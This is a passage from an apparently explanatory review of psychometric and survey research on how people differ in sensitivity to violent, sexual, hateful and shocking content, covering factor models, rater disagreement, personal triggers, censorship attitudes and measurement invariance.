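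Kan and colleagues offer another explanation. They simulated 1,000 sets of test scores from each of three models. When the second-order model was true, measures that penalize extra complexity rarely picked the wrong model. The BIC (Bayesian information criterion) always chose the true model, and the AIC wrongly preferred the bifactor model only 3.3% of the time. So the bias in the earlier simulation came largely from using the wrong measures.

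The third set of scores came from a network, in which abilities influence one another directly, with no general factor. Of the two factor models, the bifactor model fit these scores better on every measure, every time. Sensitivities could form a network too. A person who can't stand gore might avoid violent films, never get used to violence, and so become more sensitive to it. A bifactor model would probably fit the answers of such people, and the researcher would report a general sensitivity that doesn't exist as a separate trait.

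The flexibility of bifactor models may depend on more than their number of adjustable parameters. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues fitted several models to 10,000 random sets of correlations among 16 variables. Random data have no underlying structure, so a model that often fits them is too flexible. A bifactor model with three specific factors reached the researchers' chosen level of fit in 41.7% of cases, compared with 29.6% for one with five, although both had 48 parameters.

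Bader and Moshagen concluded from a similar exercise in 2022 that the number of parameters explains nearly all of the difference between bifactor models and their rivals. Bonifay and colleagues object that Bader and Moshagen's comparisons didn't hold that number constant, and the dispute is unresolved. Random correlations are also often negative, whereas those between sensitivities are nearly all positive. Both sides would still agree that a slightly higher CFI is no reason to believe in a general factor.

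Some of a bifactor model's extra fit can come from careless answers. *Parsimony in Model Selection* (2020) cites an analysis of a self-esteem questionnaire in which a bifactor model helped explain inconsistent patterns of answers, while a single factor was enough for most participants.

### Checks that go beyond fit

The simplest safeguard is to fit all the rival models to random data first, as Bonifay and colleagues did, and to compare how well they fit the real data only if they fit the random data about equally well. Kan and colleagues recommend adding a network model to the comparison. Greene, Eaton and colleagues, in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, put more weight on whether a model makes sense and is useful for the purpose at hand.

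Researchers can also examine the individual factors in a model. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* compares bifactor models by omega hierarchical and by the reliability of each factor. A good overall fit is no reason to keep a specific factor that is barely reliable or has negative loadings.

According to *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models*, a general factor is meaningful only if the domains under it are interchangeable, like draws from one large pool, and the same is true of second-order models. For harmful content, replacing violence or sexual material with, say, animal cruelty or blasphemy would have to leave general sensitivity much the same. This seems doubtful for content that provokes reactions as different as disgust and moral anger.

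Eid (2020), in *Multi-Faceted Constructs in Abnormal Psychology*, recommends choosing one domain as a reference and giving it no specific factor. If violence is the reference, the "general" factor is sensitivity to violence, and the other factors measure how much more or less a person minds sex, hate speech or gore than their sensitivity to violence would predict. In research on attention and behaviour problems, ordinary bifactor models gave inconsistent results across groups of raters, while models with a reference domain gave consistent ones. With a reference domain, however, researchers can no longer claim to have found a general sensitivity.

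### A test with four kinds of content

A second-order model cannot be tested with only three kinds of content, so it can easily look better supported than it is. The three correlations between the factors are just enough to calculate their three loadings on the general factor, so the model fits exactly as well as one with three correlated factors. Estévez-García and colleagues found that both models had a CFI of 0.972 and an RMSEA of 0.074 in their data.

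Four kinds of content give six correlations but only four loadings, which leaves something to test. In a second-order model, the correlation between two specific factors is the product of their loadings on the general factor. If the four kinds are violence (V), sexual material (S), hate speech (H) and shocking imagery (D), then

φ(V,D) × φ(S,H) = φ(V,S) × φ(D,H) = φ(V,H) × φ(D,S)

because each side equals the product of all four loadings. Treating the correlations in the opening example as correlations between factors, all three products are 0.36 in pattern A. In pattern B they are 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01. Pattern B therefore counts against a single general factor above the four kinds, even though all its correlations are positive.

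To favour the combined view over a one-factor view, a study would need to find that correlations between the kinds of sensitivity stay well below 1 after correcting for measurement error. The specific factors should also be reliable, reappear in a new sample and predict something outside the questionnaire. One result of this sort is that right-wing authoritarianism is linked in opposite directions to support for censoring pornography and support for censoring hate speech.

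If this view is better than a pure several-factor account, all six correlations should be clearly positive, even when half the questions are reversed to cancel the habit of agreeing. The three products should be about equal, and omega hierarchical should be high. The general factor would be more believable if a trait such as anxiety predicted sensitivity to all four kinds of content, roughly in proportion to their loadings. If the products were clearly unequal, a model with two broader groups, such as physical and social threats, might fit better.

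No published study seems to have run this test on all four kinds of content. Zhang's surveys, Lambe's scale and the disgust questionnaires each leave out at least two of them. The combined view fits the scattered results better than either extreme, but partly because it would fit almost any set of moderate positive correlations.

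## The view that sensitivity is personal and depends on context

Models with general and specific sensitivities all have a leftover term, eᵢ, for whatever is unique to one question. On a fourth view, that term accounts for most of what disturbs people. "Ines minds gore" would then be too coarse. She might dread open wounds but feel nothing about corpses, for reasons in her past that no researcher would think to ask about.

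### Pregnancy announcements, jewellery and burgers

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed twelve people for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, all of whom could recall having recently been distressed by ordinary online content for personal reasons. They recruited participants through university mailing lists, mental health forums and Reddit communities about phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and spoke to each for about an hour.

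After a miscarriage, one woman found her friends' pregnancy announcements so painful that she stayed offline for months. Another had a phobia of jewellery, which is almost impossible to avoid in photographs of people. A vegan saw cruelty in food advertisements that most people find harmless. A military veteran with PTSD couldn't bear political content, because he had once been ordered to stand by while civilians came under attack. All four could get average scores on questionnaires about violence, sexual material, hate speech and shocking imagery, because none of this content fits those categories as usually understood.

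The triggers were also narrow. For the woman with the jewellery phobia, piercings were the worst, and metal was worse than other materials. A man with an eating disorder wanted to see his friends at restaurants but not the food on their plates. Presentation mattered too. The vegan found a burger easier to look at when it was well done and covered in sauce. A woman with a phobia of centipedes could tolerate more on some days than others, and she followed and unfollowed accounts to match. Things with a similar appearance could also set off her fear, such as the brain coral in her son's ocean book.

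Rashed and Jahanbakhsh chose their interviewees because their sensitivities were unusual, so the interviews show that such sensitivities exist but not how common they are. The paper cites estimates that 10–20% of known pregnancies end in loss, that about 9% of people have an eating disorder, and that 3–4% of adults have PTSD in a given year. Personal triggers could therefore be common overall even if each one is rare, though many people with these histories won't react as the interviewees did.

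Some of the examples also fit the theories they seem to challenge. The woman with the jewellery phobia said it "feels gross and dirty", which sounds like pathogen disgust at an unusual object. The vegan sees a victim where others don't, as the theory of dyadic morality predicts. General traits may influence how strongly people react to the things their histories have made them sensitive to.

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh later built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that does more than filter keywords. Users describe in their own words what they want to avoid, and the software changes only that part of a post, for example by editing the food out of a group photograph. A filter can apply to text, images or both, and can expire after a day or a week. In two user studies, people felt safer and more in control. These results don't show that personalized filters served people much better than a few well-chosen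 categories would have.

### Splitting up the variance

To measure how personal sensitivity is, researchers can ask many people to rate the same set of items and divide each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + person + item + (person × kind) + (person × item) + noise

The person part is how much someone minds the items in general, and the item part is how much an item disturbs people in general. The person-by-kind part is a person's extra dislike of one kind of content, such as sexual material. The person-by-item part is their reaction to a single item, such as one picture, beyond what the other parts predict. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

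Take four people who rate four pictures from 1 (not disturbing) to 9 (extremely disturbing). The numbers are invented.

| | Open wound | Corpse | Sex scene | Nude portrait | Average, shocking | Average, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Tomas | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Lena | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Omar | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Every picture averages 5, and nobody minds one kind more than the other. Of the total variance of 10, 1 comes from Ruth and Tomas being slightly more sensitive overall than Lena and Omar, and 9 comes from particular people's reactions to particular pictures. But the averages in the last two columns correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis of them would show only one general sensitivity, even though Ruth and Tomas, who have identical averages, are six points apart on every picture.

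Real ratings contain all five parts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the split is as follows.

| Part | Share of the variance in single ratings |
|---|---|
| Person | 10% |
| Item | 25% |
| Person × kind | 5% |
| Person × item | 40% |
| Noise | 20% |

Now everyone rates 20 pictures of each of the four kinds of content, and the researcher averages each person's ratings by kind. Averaging doesn't change the person part (10) or the person-by-kind part (5), but it divides the person-by-item part and the noise by 20. The person-by-item part, which was the largest part of the original variance, falls to 2, and the noise falls to 1. The item part drops out because everyone sees the same pictures. The averages then have a variance of 18 across people, of which 10 is common to all four kinds, so the averages for any two kinds correlate at 10/18, or 0.56. The eigenvalues are 2.7, 0.4, 0.4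 and 0.4, almost the same as in pattern A.

Survey questions about "pornography" or "graphic violence" in general have a similar effect, since people have to average their own reactions before they answer. Reactions to individual films could therefore still be very personal, even though Zhang found a correlation of 0.58 between felt offence at pornography and at media violence.

Analysing the pictures one by one wouldn't solve the problem, because a reaction specific to one picture doesn't affect any other answer and so ends up in eᵢ with the noise. In the invented survey, two pictures of the same kind correlate at only 0.20 and two of different kinds at 0.13. The stories in McGrath and Haslam's scale correlated about as weakly, so real answers can be this weakly related. Such low correlations could come from personal reactions or from noise.

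### Telling taste from noise

If each person rates each picture only once, the person-by-item part can't be separated from the noise, and together they make up 60% of the variance. *Deciphering moral intuition*, an experiment with short moral stories, reports that 98.1% of the variance was at the level of the story, so differences in respondents' overall leniency explain very little of it. But that 98.1% includes personal reactions to particular stories and noise, as well as real differences between the stories.

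Asking the same people to rate the same items again helps separate personal reactions from noise, because only the personal reactions should recur. This method has worked well in research on taste, where *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found from repeated ratings that private taste made up 59% to 75% of the stable variance, depending on the style of voice, even without counting how generous each listener was overall.

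The results for offensive language give less support to the personal view. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 American crowdworkers labelled 50 posts as offensive or not, then repeated the task two weeks later. A person's two labels for the same post differed 25.6% of the time, and labels from two different people differed 31.7% of the time. If inconsistency produces as much disagreement between two people as it does within one person, it accounts for about 81% of the disagreement between people (25.6/31.7). That leaves about 19% for lasting differences of any kind, including overall strictness.

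That estimate is rough because the sample was small and earlier raters had disagreed about the posts, so many were probably ambiguous. Some of the inconsistency may also be real change, like the changing tolerance of the woman who feared centipedes. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify subjective posts as those on which people disagree with each other but not with themselves. But experts' labels of the posts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward were not significantly related to agreement between raters or to raters' agreement with themselves.

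*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers some evidence that disagreement isn't just carelessness. It examines pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58.2% of these pairs, the words both raters highlighted made up at least half of the words highlighted by either. These raters seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. But a single rater who was unsure which label fit could also highlight the same words and choose a different label a week later.

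Estimates of how much of a judgement is personal also depend on the design of the study. According to *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, people agree more when the faces are more varied and when the answers are yes or no. For harmful content, people would seem to agree much more if they rated images ranging from kittens to dead bodies than if they rated a set of similar war photographs.

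### Predicting individual raters

If a short list of traits captured sensitivity, a model given those traits should be able to predict a new person's ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this for age, gender, race and education in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, on five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered the offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment of texts and the safety of conversations with AI. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographic traits, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

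When the model had seen the raters but not the texts, the demographic traits improved its predictions a little and the rater's ID improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID made no substantial difference. For raters the model had never seen, the traits barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, whom the model could identify individually. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had used the traits as a substitute for the rater's ID and had learned very little about how traits such as age relate to offence.

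This is strong evidence against predicting sensitivity from those four traits, at least for American raters. The datasets didn't include psychological traits such as disgust, so the result doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't show that people's reactions are specific to single items. An ID lets a model learn how strict a rater is compared with others, which is a single number, so the ID would have an advantage even if sensitivity were purely general. The model's success on new texts is evidence against the most extreme form of the personal view, because a reaction confined to one item can't help to predict reactions to others.

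Other studies also find that demographic groups are poor guides to individuals. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* describes an analysis in which participants rated how racist tweets were, and people of the same race disagreed with each other as much as the participants as a whole did. The text alone also only partly predicts how much raters will disagree. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) made predictions from the text that correlated with the actual disagreement at about 0.3 for toxic comments and 0.45 for hate speech.

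Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed raters and texts together in four datasets of harmful language, allowing for each rater's overall strictness. In two of the datasets, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Effects often depended on a combination of characteristics. For example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In a third dataset, Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 raters into two halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, although everyone had rated the same pool of comments under the same instructions.

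In the fourth dataset, the only characteristics with clear effects in all three analysed subsets were whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. This is weaker evidence that sensitivity depends on the individual item than it seems, because wanting a comment removed is close to judging it toxic.

### Fiction, news and unexpected exposure

The effect of setting supports the personal view only if it differs between people. If everyone finds real footage of a killing one point worse than the same scene in a film, their sensitivity relative to one another stays the same, and the setting is just another feature of the item. *Ewww*, a study of disgust, reports an average effect of this kind, with people rating real nauseating things as more disgusting than pictures of them. People did differ in the interviews with Rashed and Jahanbakhsh. The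 veteran found text more distressing than images because it left more to his imagination, while the woman with the centipede phobia found text less threatening and used it as a warning that a picture might follow.

Surprise and consent may also matter. *Reactions to Unsolicited Violent, and Sexual, Explicit Media Content* (Nicklin, Swain and Lloyd, 2020) surveyed 225 social media users, three quarters of them women, about explicit sexual and violent material that friends or contacts had sent them unasked. Participants rated how funny, exciting and disturbing they found it, and those who had never received any imagined their reaction. Women found both kinds more disturbing than men did, but gender accounted for only about 10% of the variance for sexual content and 4% for violent content.

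People who had received violent content more than once or twice found it funnier and more exciting than people who had never received any, but not clearly less disturbing. Evidently people can be both amused and disturbed by such material, and repeated exposure doesn't seem to make it less disturbing. However, the survey can't show whether exposure caused the amusement or whether friends send more of this material to people who laugh at it.

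The study had no comparison group of people who had asked for the content, so it can't show how much surprise adds. Nicklin and colleagues do cite earlier research in which consent strongly affected how people experienced sexual images. They also contrast violent clips that friends share as entertainment with footage of police violence, which can distress viewers but also move them to support reform. A better test would show the same people closely matched clips, some as news and some as drama, some chosen and some unannounced. It would then check whether the people most sensitive in one setting were also the most sensitive in the others.

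### Single reactions and average behaviour

The usual reply to the personal view is that traits can predict average behaviour well even when single reactions are idiosyncratic. In the invented survey, a perfect measure of general sensitivity would correlate at only 0.37 with people's ratings of any one picture, because most of the differences in those ratings come from personal reactions and noise. It would correlate at 0.91 with their average rating of all 80 pictures, because most of the personal reactions and noise cancel out in the average.

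There is some evidence of this. Scores on Scrivner's morbid curiosity scale, for example, were a good predictor of how many morbid options people chose in total. In Maurer and colleagues' third dataset, one trait, how much people valued the moral foundation of care, predicted ratings by itself in both halves of the sample. *A robust multivariate structure of interindividual covariation* reports that people's ratings of the same short visual story varied considerably, but that their arousal was still related to their psychological and social characteristics.

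The reply is convincing as a way to predict how many posts a person will object to in a month, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to show them the next one. The woman who had miscarried was avoiding one kind of post, and a filter set to her average sensitivity would have let those posts through.

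## How the answer changes with the question people are asked

The woman who stayed offline after her miscarriage presumably didn't want pregnancy announcements banned. She would score high on a question about how much such posts upset her and low on one about whether a platform should remove them. Most studies so far have each used one kind of question. The disgust questionnaires cover feelings, the Words Can Harm Scale covers harm, and Lambe's scale covers censorship. This difference may explain some of the disagreement over the number of dimensions.

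To find out, researchers need the same people's answers to several questions about several kinds of content. Zhang's two American surveys come closest.

### Offence and censorship among students

The 544 students in Zhang's first survey rated how much pornography, media violence and portrayals of excessive drinking would offend them, and then how much they would support censoring each. Drinking isn't one of the four kinds of content covered here, but it is a useful comparison.

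| | Felt offence | Support for censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography with drinking | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Pornography with violence | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Drinking with violence | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| First eigenvalue | 2.19 | 2.44 |
| Share of the total variance | 73% | 81% |

Both columns resemble pattern A, with one large dimension, but support for censorship is closer to a single dimension than felt offence is. The difference comes mainly from the correlation between drinking and violence, which differs by 0.21 between the two columns. The correlation between pornography and drinking differs by only 0.06, which is on the borderline of what chance could produce in a sample of this size.

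The shares of 73% and 81% are weaker evidence for a single dimension than they seem, because they come from only three questions. With three questions, the first eigenvalue accounts for a third of the variance even if the answers are uncorrelated. If every pair of questions correlates at 0.6, the share is 73% with three questions but only 64% with ten. Three questions also can't test a one-factor model, just as three kinds of content can't test a second-order one. The one-factor model fits exactly, with loadings of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.71 for felt offence.

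The survey's choice of content and its wording also favour finding a single dimension. It had no questions about shocking imagery or hate speech, and hate speech provides some of the best evidence for separate sensitivities. Within each set of three questions, only the name of the content changed, so a student's habit of choosing high or low numbers would have raised all the correlations in the table.

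### A general attitude to censorship?

The most revealing correlations are those between the two sets of questions.

| | Censor pornography | Censor drinking | Censor violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offended by pornography | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Offended by drinking | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Offended by violence | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Students' support for censoring violence correlated at 0.42 with being offended by violence, but at 0.77 with support for censoring portrayals of drinking. Support for censoring drinking scenes was therefore a much better predictor of support for censoring violence (59% of the variance) than being offended by violence was (18%).

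A single sensitivity behind all six answers can't produce this pattern. If there were only one factor, the product test described earlier for four kinds of content would also apply to four questions, and the three products would be equal. For the two questions about violence and the two about drinking, the products are 0.43, 0.19 and 0.12.

The students also differed more in how they answered the two questions than in which content they minded. The combination that adds the three offence answers and subtracts the three censorship answers, with weights scaled as in the first example of eigenvalues, has a variance of 1.10. The equivalent combination for content, which adds both answers about pornography and subtracts both answers about violence, has a variance of only 0.49. Students' total scores for offence and censorship correlate at about 0.52. By Sheppard's theorem, roughly 32% of students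 would be above the median on one total and below it on the other, and many of these students are easily offended but tolerant of what others watch, or the reverse.

One explanation is that people have a general attitude to censorship, which they apply to whatever content a survey names. Noise in the answers isn't enough to explain the results. If the censorship questions are all about equally noisy, a correlation of 0.77 between two of them means that noise makes up at most 23% of the variance in each. Similarly, the correlation of 0.58 between offence at violence and at pornography limits noise to 42% of the variance in those answers. If students wanted violence censored only because it offended them, their answers about being offended by violence and wanting it censored would still correlate at √(0.77 × 0.58) = 0.67 or more.

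Similar wording doesn't fully explain the gap either. A habit of choosing high numbers that loads 0.4 on each question adds 0.16 to their correlation, which is less than half of the gap between 0.42 and 0.77. The offence questions also shared wording, yet their answers were less closely related.

The strongest reason for caution is Zhang's second survey, of 727 adults. Their felt offence correlated with support for censoring the same content at 0.73 for pornography, 0.68 for beer commercials and 0.64 for violence, compared with 0.55, 0.46 and 0.42 among the students. The adults were asked about "graphic violence" rather than the broader "media violence", so they may have had more similar material in mind when they answered the two questions. Zhang doesn't report how strongly the adults' answers about different kinds of content correlated, though the data are public. A general attitude to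 censorship probably exists, but the students' answers may exaggerate how distinct it is from personal sensitivity.

Two surveys give little support to the idea that a commitment to free speech is such an attitude. *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (Jhaver and Amy Zhang, 2023) surveyed 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content on social media. With other characteristics held constant, people who valued free speech more were slightly less likely to want platforms to ban hate speech (a weight of −0.10). For violent and sexual content the weights were −0.04 and −0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. *Bans vs. Warning Labels* (Jhaver, 2023) asked 1,023 adults about banning whole online communities that often feature such content, and found no clear link between valuing free speech and support for bans for any of the three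 kinds.

This may be due more to the measure than to the principle. People in both surveys rated statements such as "Freedom of expression is essential to democracy", and their average agreement was about 5.4 out of 7. Statements that most people endorse do little to distinguish those who would ban content from those who wouldn't. Another possible predictor of support for censorship is paternalism, the belief that other people need protection. It was the strongest predictor in *Behind the third-person effect* (McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, 2001), although Zhang describes the evidence from other studies as mixed.

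### Harm to oneself and harm to others

People expect media to affect others more than themselves, a tendency the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. This makes it easy to be paternalistic. *Understanding the third-person perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) combined the results of 106 studies and found that the effect is robust and doesn't depend on the details of the research procedure.

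In Jhaver and Zhang's survey, people rated the influence of hate speech on others' attitudes and behaviour at 5.28 out of 7, and its influence on their own at 3.89. The gaps for violent and sexual content were about as large. If everyone in a representative sample judged correctly, the two averages would be about the same, so some of these ratings must be wrong. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that the public overestimates the effects on others. People could equally be underestimating the effects on themselves, and the survey can't show which is true.

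Researchers also use "third-person effect" for the claim that seeing others as more affected than oneself leads people to support censorship. *Is the third person effect real?* (Chung and Moon, 2016) reanalysed 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants. It found that the presumed effect on others predicts attitudes to censorship better than the gap between the presumed effects on others and on oneself, although the claim suggests that the gap matters most.

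Among the 727 adults in Zhang's data, ratings of how much graphic violence harms oneself and how much it harms others correlated at 0.78, so people who saw more danger to others usually saw more danger to themselves. Subtracting one rating from the other removes most of what they have in common. The published figures imply that the difference correlates at only about 0.09 with support for censoring violence, while the rating of harm to others correlates at 0.47.

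#### Offence against harm

Zhang then tested which perceptions best predicted the adults' support for censorship, holding the other perceptions, age, sex and race constant. Each number in the table below is the expected change in support, on a seven-point scale, when a perception rises by one point.

| | Pornography | Beer commercials | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offends me | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
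| Offends others | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Harms me | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Harms others | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Personal offence was the strongest predictor of support for censorship for all three kinds of content, followed by harm to others, and the difference between the two was statistically significant in each case. Perceived offence to others made no clear difference, so people's support for censorship doesn't seem to depend on protecting others' feelings. Zhang suggests that concern about harm to others reflects the moral foundation of care and that personal offence reflects purity, but acknowledges that this makes it puzzling that offence matters more even for violence.

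Felt offence had about six times the weight of harm to others in support for censoring pornography, but less than twice the weight in support for censoring violence. Two people who equally support censoring both may therefore have different mixes of reasons. On average, the adults found graphic violence more offensive than pornography (3.84 against 3.27) but thought pornography more likely to change other people's behaviour (3.78 against 3.30).

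Zhang's questions probably understate the role of harm. They covered only one harm for each kind of content, namely promiscuity for pornography, binge drinking for beer commercials and violent behaviour for graphic violence. Someone who wants pornography banned because it exploits performers, or violent images banned because they traumatize viewers, could give low answers to both harm questions. If such people also find the content offensive, the analysis would attribute some of the effect of harm to felt offence. A single survey also can't show what causes what, since people who already want something banned may describe it as more offensive.

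The result may not extend to hate speech either. Guo and Johnson (2020), in *Third-Person Effect and Hate Speech Censorship on Facebook*, found that people who thought hateful messages affected them personally were more supportive of censoring such messages and more willing to flag them. Among Zhang's adults, by contrast, ratings of harm to themselves made little difference. In Jhaver and Zhang's survey, the perceived effect on others strongly predicted support for banning hate speech (standardized weight 0.48). But neither study compared these effects with felt offence. The victims of hate speech may never see it, so someone could want it removed for their sake without being upset by it.

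### Bans, labels and filters

Support for content moderation depends heavily on which measure people are asked about. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), 85% of respondents wanted search engines to inform users about potentially offensive results, and 54% wanted such results to reach fewer people. On removing the results, 43% were in favor and 41% were opposed.

The restriction can even change which kind of content people seem to mind most, as Jhaver's survey of attitudes to online communities shows:

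| | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a ban | 70.8% | 69.8% | 56.6% |
| Support a warning label | 75.2% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Prefer a ban to a label or no action | 45.1% | 39.8% | 28.8% |

Support for bans was highest for hate speech and lowest for sexual content, while support for warning labels followed the opposite order, with smaller differences. Hate speech and violence were almost the same when people rated bans alone, but differed by five points when they had to choose. These results show that questions about bans and labels aren't interchangeable measures of sensitivity, but because they are averages, they don't show how many dimensions people differ on.

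Commitment to free speech also matters more when people have an alternative to a ban. Jhaver and Zhang asked whether platforms should offer a setting that lets each user decide how much of a given kind of content to filter out. People who valued free speech more were more likely to support this setting for all three kinds of content, with weights of 0.17 to 0.22. When everyone had to choose between the setting and a platform-wide ban, between 52% and 55% chose the setting. For hate speech, above-median support for free speech multiplied the odds of choosing the setting by 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Seeing more harm to others lowered those odds, presumably because a personal filter doesn't protect anyone else.

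People respond differently to specific examples than to general questions. *What we learned about free speech in 2025* (Zilinsky, 2025) reports a survey in which 74% of Americans called free speech a core value that should have priority. Yet people became more willing to support penalties, from showing a post to fewer users to suspending an account, when they read about specific cases of threatening speech. Their support often depended on who was being threatened. A survey about "hate speech" in general may therefore measure people's principles, while one that shows actual posts also measures their sympathy for the target.

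### Choosing a measure

A personal filter changes only what its user sees, so its settings should depend on what that person wants to avoid. Felt offence is closer to that preference than perceived harm or support for restriction, but doesn't match it exactly. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 social media users as they tried out several filters. Many were reluctant to choose strict settings because they feared missing relevant posts or wanted to hear other people out, even if the posts might offend them. A filter that hid everything they found offensive would be too strict for these users.

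It is safer to ask people separately what they want to see and what others should be allowed to see. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 Americans both questions about 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. When people didn't want to see a comment, 70% of the time they also thought it shouldn't be allowed online. The overlap is large, and Kumar and colleagues see no strong distinction between the two answers, but a personal filter based on people's views about removal would still let through 30% of the comments they would rather not see.

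The errors would also affect some people more than others. About 30% of participants wouldn't have removed any of the comments they rated, yet about a tenth of this group rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A filter trained only on their views about removal would hide nothing from them, however much the comments upset them.

A rule for everyone needs different evidence. Under Mill's harm principle, content shouldn't be banned just because many people find it repellent, so lawmakers and platforms that accept the principle need to know what harm it does. Ratings of perceived harm show what the public fears, but the third-person effect makes them a poor substitute for research on actual effects. Support for restriction shows whether people would accept a rule, if the question names the rule and its alternatives. By itself, it is a poor guide to how much harm people see, because in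 Zhang's survey it depended more on personal offence than on perceived harm. Asking about harm and restriction separately would show whether people want a rule because they think the content is dangerous or mainly because they dislike it.

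## Whether the pattern holds across countries and social groups

Most studies of sensitivity cover a single country, usually the United States. The structure of sensitivity could differ between Americans and Egyptians, or between women and men. Comparing average scores can't settle this, because averages also depend on how people in each group understand the questions.

### When a question works the same way in two groups

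A survey might ask how disturbing it would be to see a woman sunbathing topless. In a country where this is common on beaches, only very sensitive people will rate it as very disturbing. In a country where it is illegal, people of average sensitivity might give the same rating. The same answer then indicates different levels of sensitivity in the two countries.

A scale has measurement invariance if its questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. To express this, we can add an intercept, νᵢ, to the one-factor model:

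xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢG + eᵢ

The intercept is the expected answer of a person whose general sensitivity, G, is zero, which researchers usually define as the average of one of the groups. The sunbathing question has a higher intercept in the country where topless sunbathing is illegal. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe a series of increasingly strict requirements:

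| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which factors | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How sensitivity varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average sensitivity |

Researchers test for invariance by fitting the same model in every group, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If the CFI drops by more than about 0.01 at any step, they usually conclude that the groups differ in that respect. Exact invariance is rare in survey data, so many researchers accept partial invariance, in which at least two questions per factor have equal loadings and intercepts, or use newer methods that allow small differences in all the loadings and intercepts.

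When a questionnaire fails these tests, its scores can be impossible to compare. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of soldiers who answered a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress before and after serving in Afghanistan or Iraq. The questions worked so differently after deployment that comparing the two sets of scores was virtually impossible. Surveys of violent content could have the same problem if people who have lived through a war mean something different by "disturbing" than other people do.

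Even full invariance wouldn't guarantee that sensitivity has the same structure everywhere. In a model with correlated factors, the questions about violence and sex could work identically in two countries while the correlation between the factors, φ, was 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. Researchers therefore have to compare these correlations too, which invariance makes possible.

### What a difference in averages can show

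If the loadings and intercepts are the same in two groups, the gap between their average answers to a question depends only on the gap in general sensitivity:

gap in xᵢ = λᵢ × gap in G

One group can therefore be much more sensitive than another even though sensitivity has the same structure in both. Conversely, two countries could have the same average sensitivity to each of the four kinds of content while one fits pattern A and the other pattern B.

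Group averages can still be evidence against a simple explanation, as were the opposite links between right-wing authoritarianism and two kinds of censorship. If one group minds violence more than another group does but minds sex less, the two can't differ only in general sensitivity. They may differ in specific sensitivities, or the questions may have different intercepts in each group, and the averages can't show which.

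Combining groups can also create the appearance of a general factor. Suppose sensitivities to violence and to sex are unrelated within each of two countries, but people in one country score, on average, a standard deviation higher on both. In a combined sample with equal numbers from each country, the two sensitivities correlate at 0.20. If one country is instead a standard deviation higher on violence and the other a standard deviation higher on sex, the correlation is −0.20.

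### Thirty groups of raters

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared social groups' reactions to several kinds of content. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Of these, 300 are sexually explicit, 250 are violent and 450 are biased. The bias category includes stereotypes as well as hate, so it is broader than hate speech.

The 637 raters came from 30 similarly sized groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each rater scored about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The wording was "harmful or offensive", which mixes perceived harm with felt offence.

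Agreement between raters was only 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters. Raters unanimously judged 44% of the images in the source collection unsafe, compared with 5.5% in DIVE. People would presumably agree more about a typical set of harmful and harmless images.

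To compare groups, the researchers imitated an ordinary safety evaluation, in which a few people rate each image. For each image, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They then counted the images that the group would usually flag as unsafe but everyone else would not.

Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each of the three categories, and they also flagged most of the images that men did. We would expect this if women were slightly more sensitive in general, though they could also have a separate reason for minding each kind of content.

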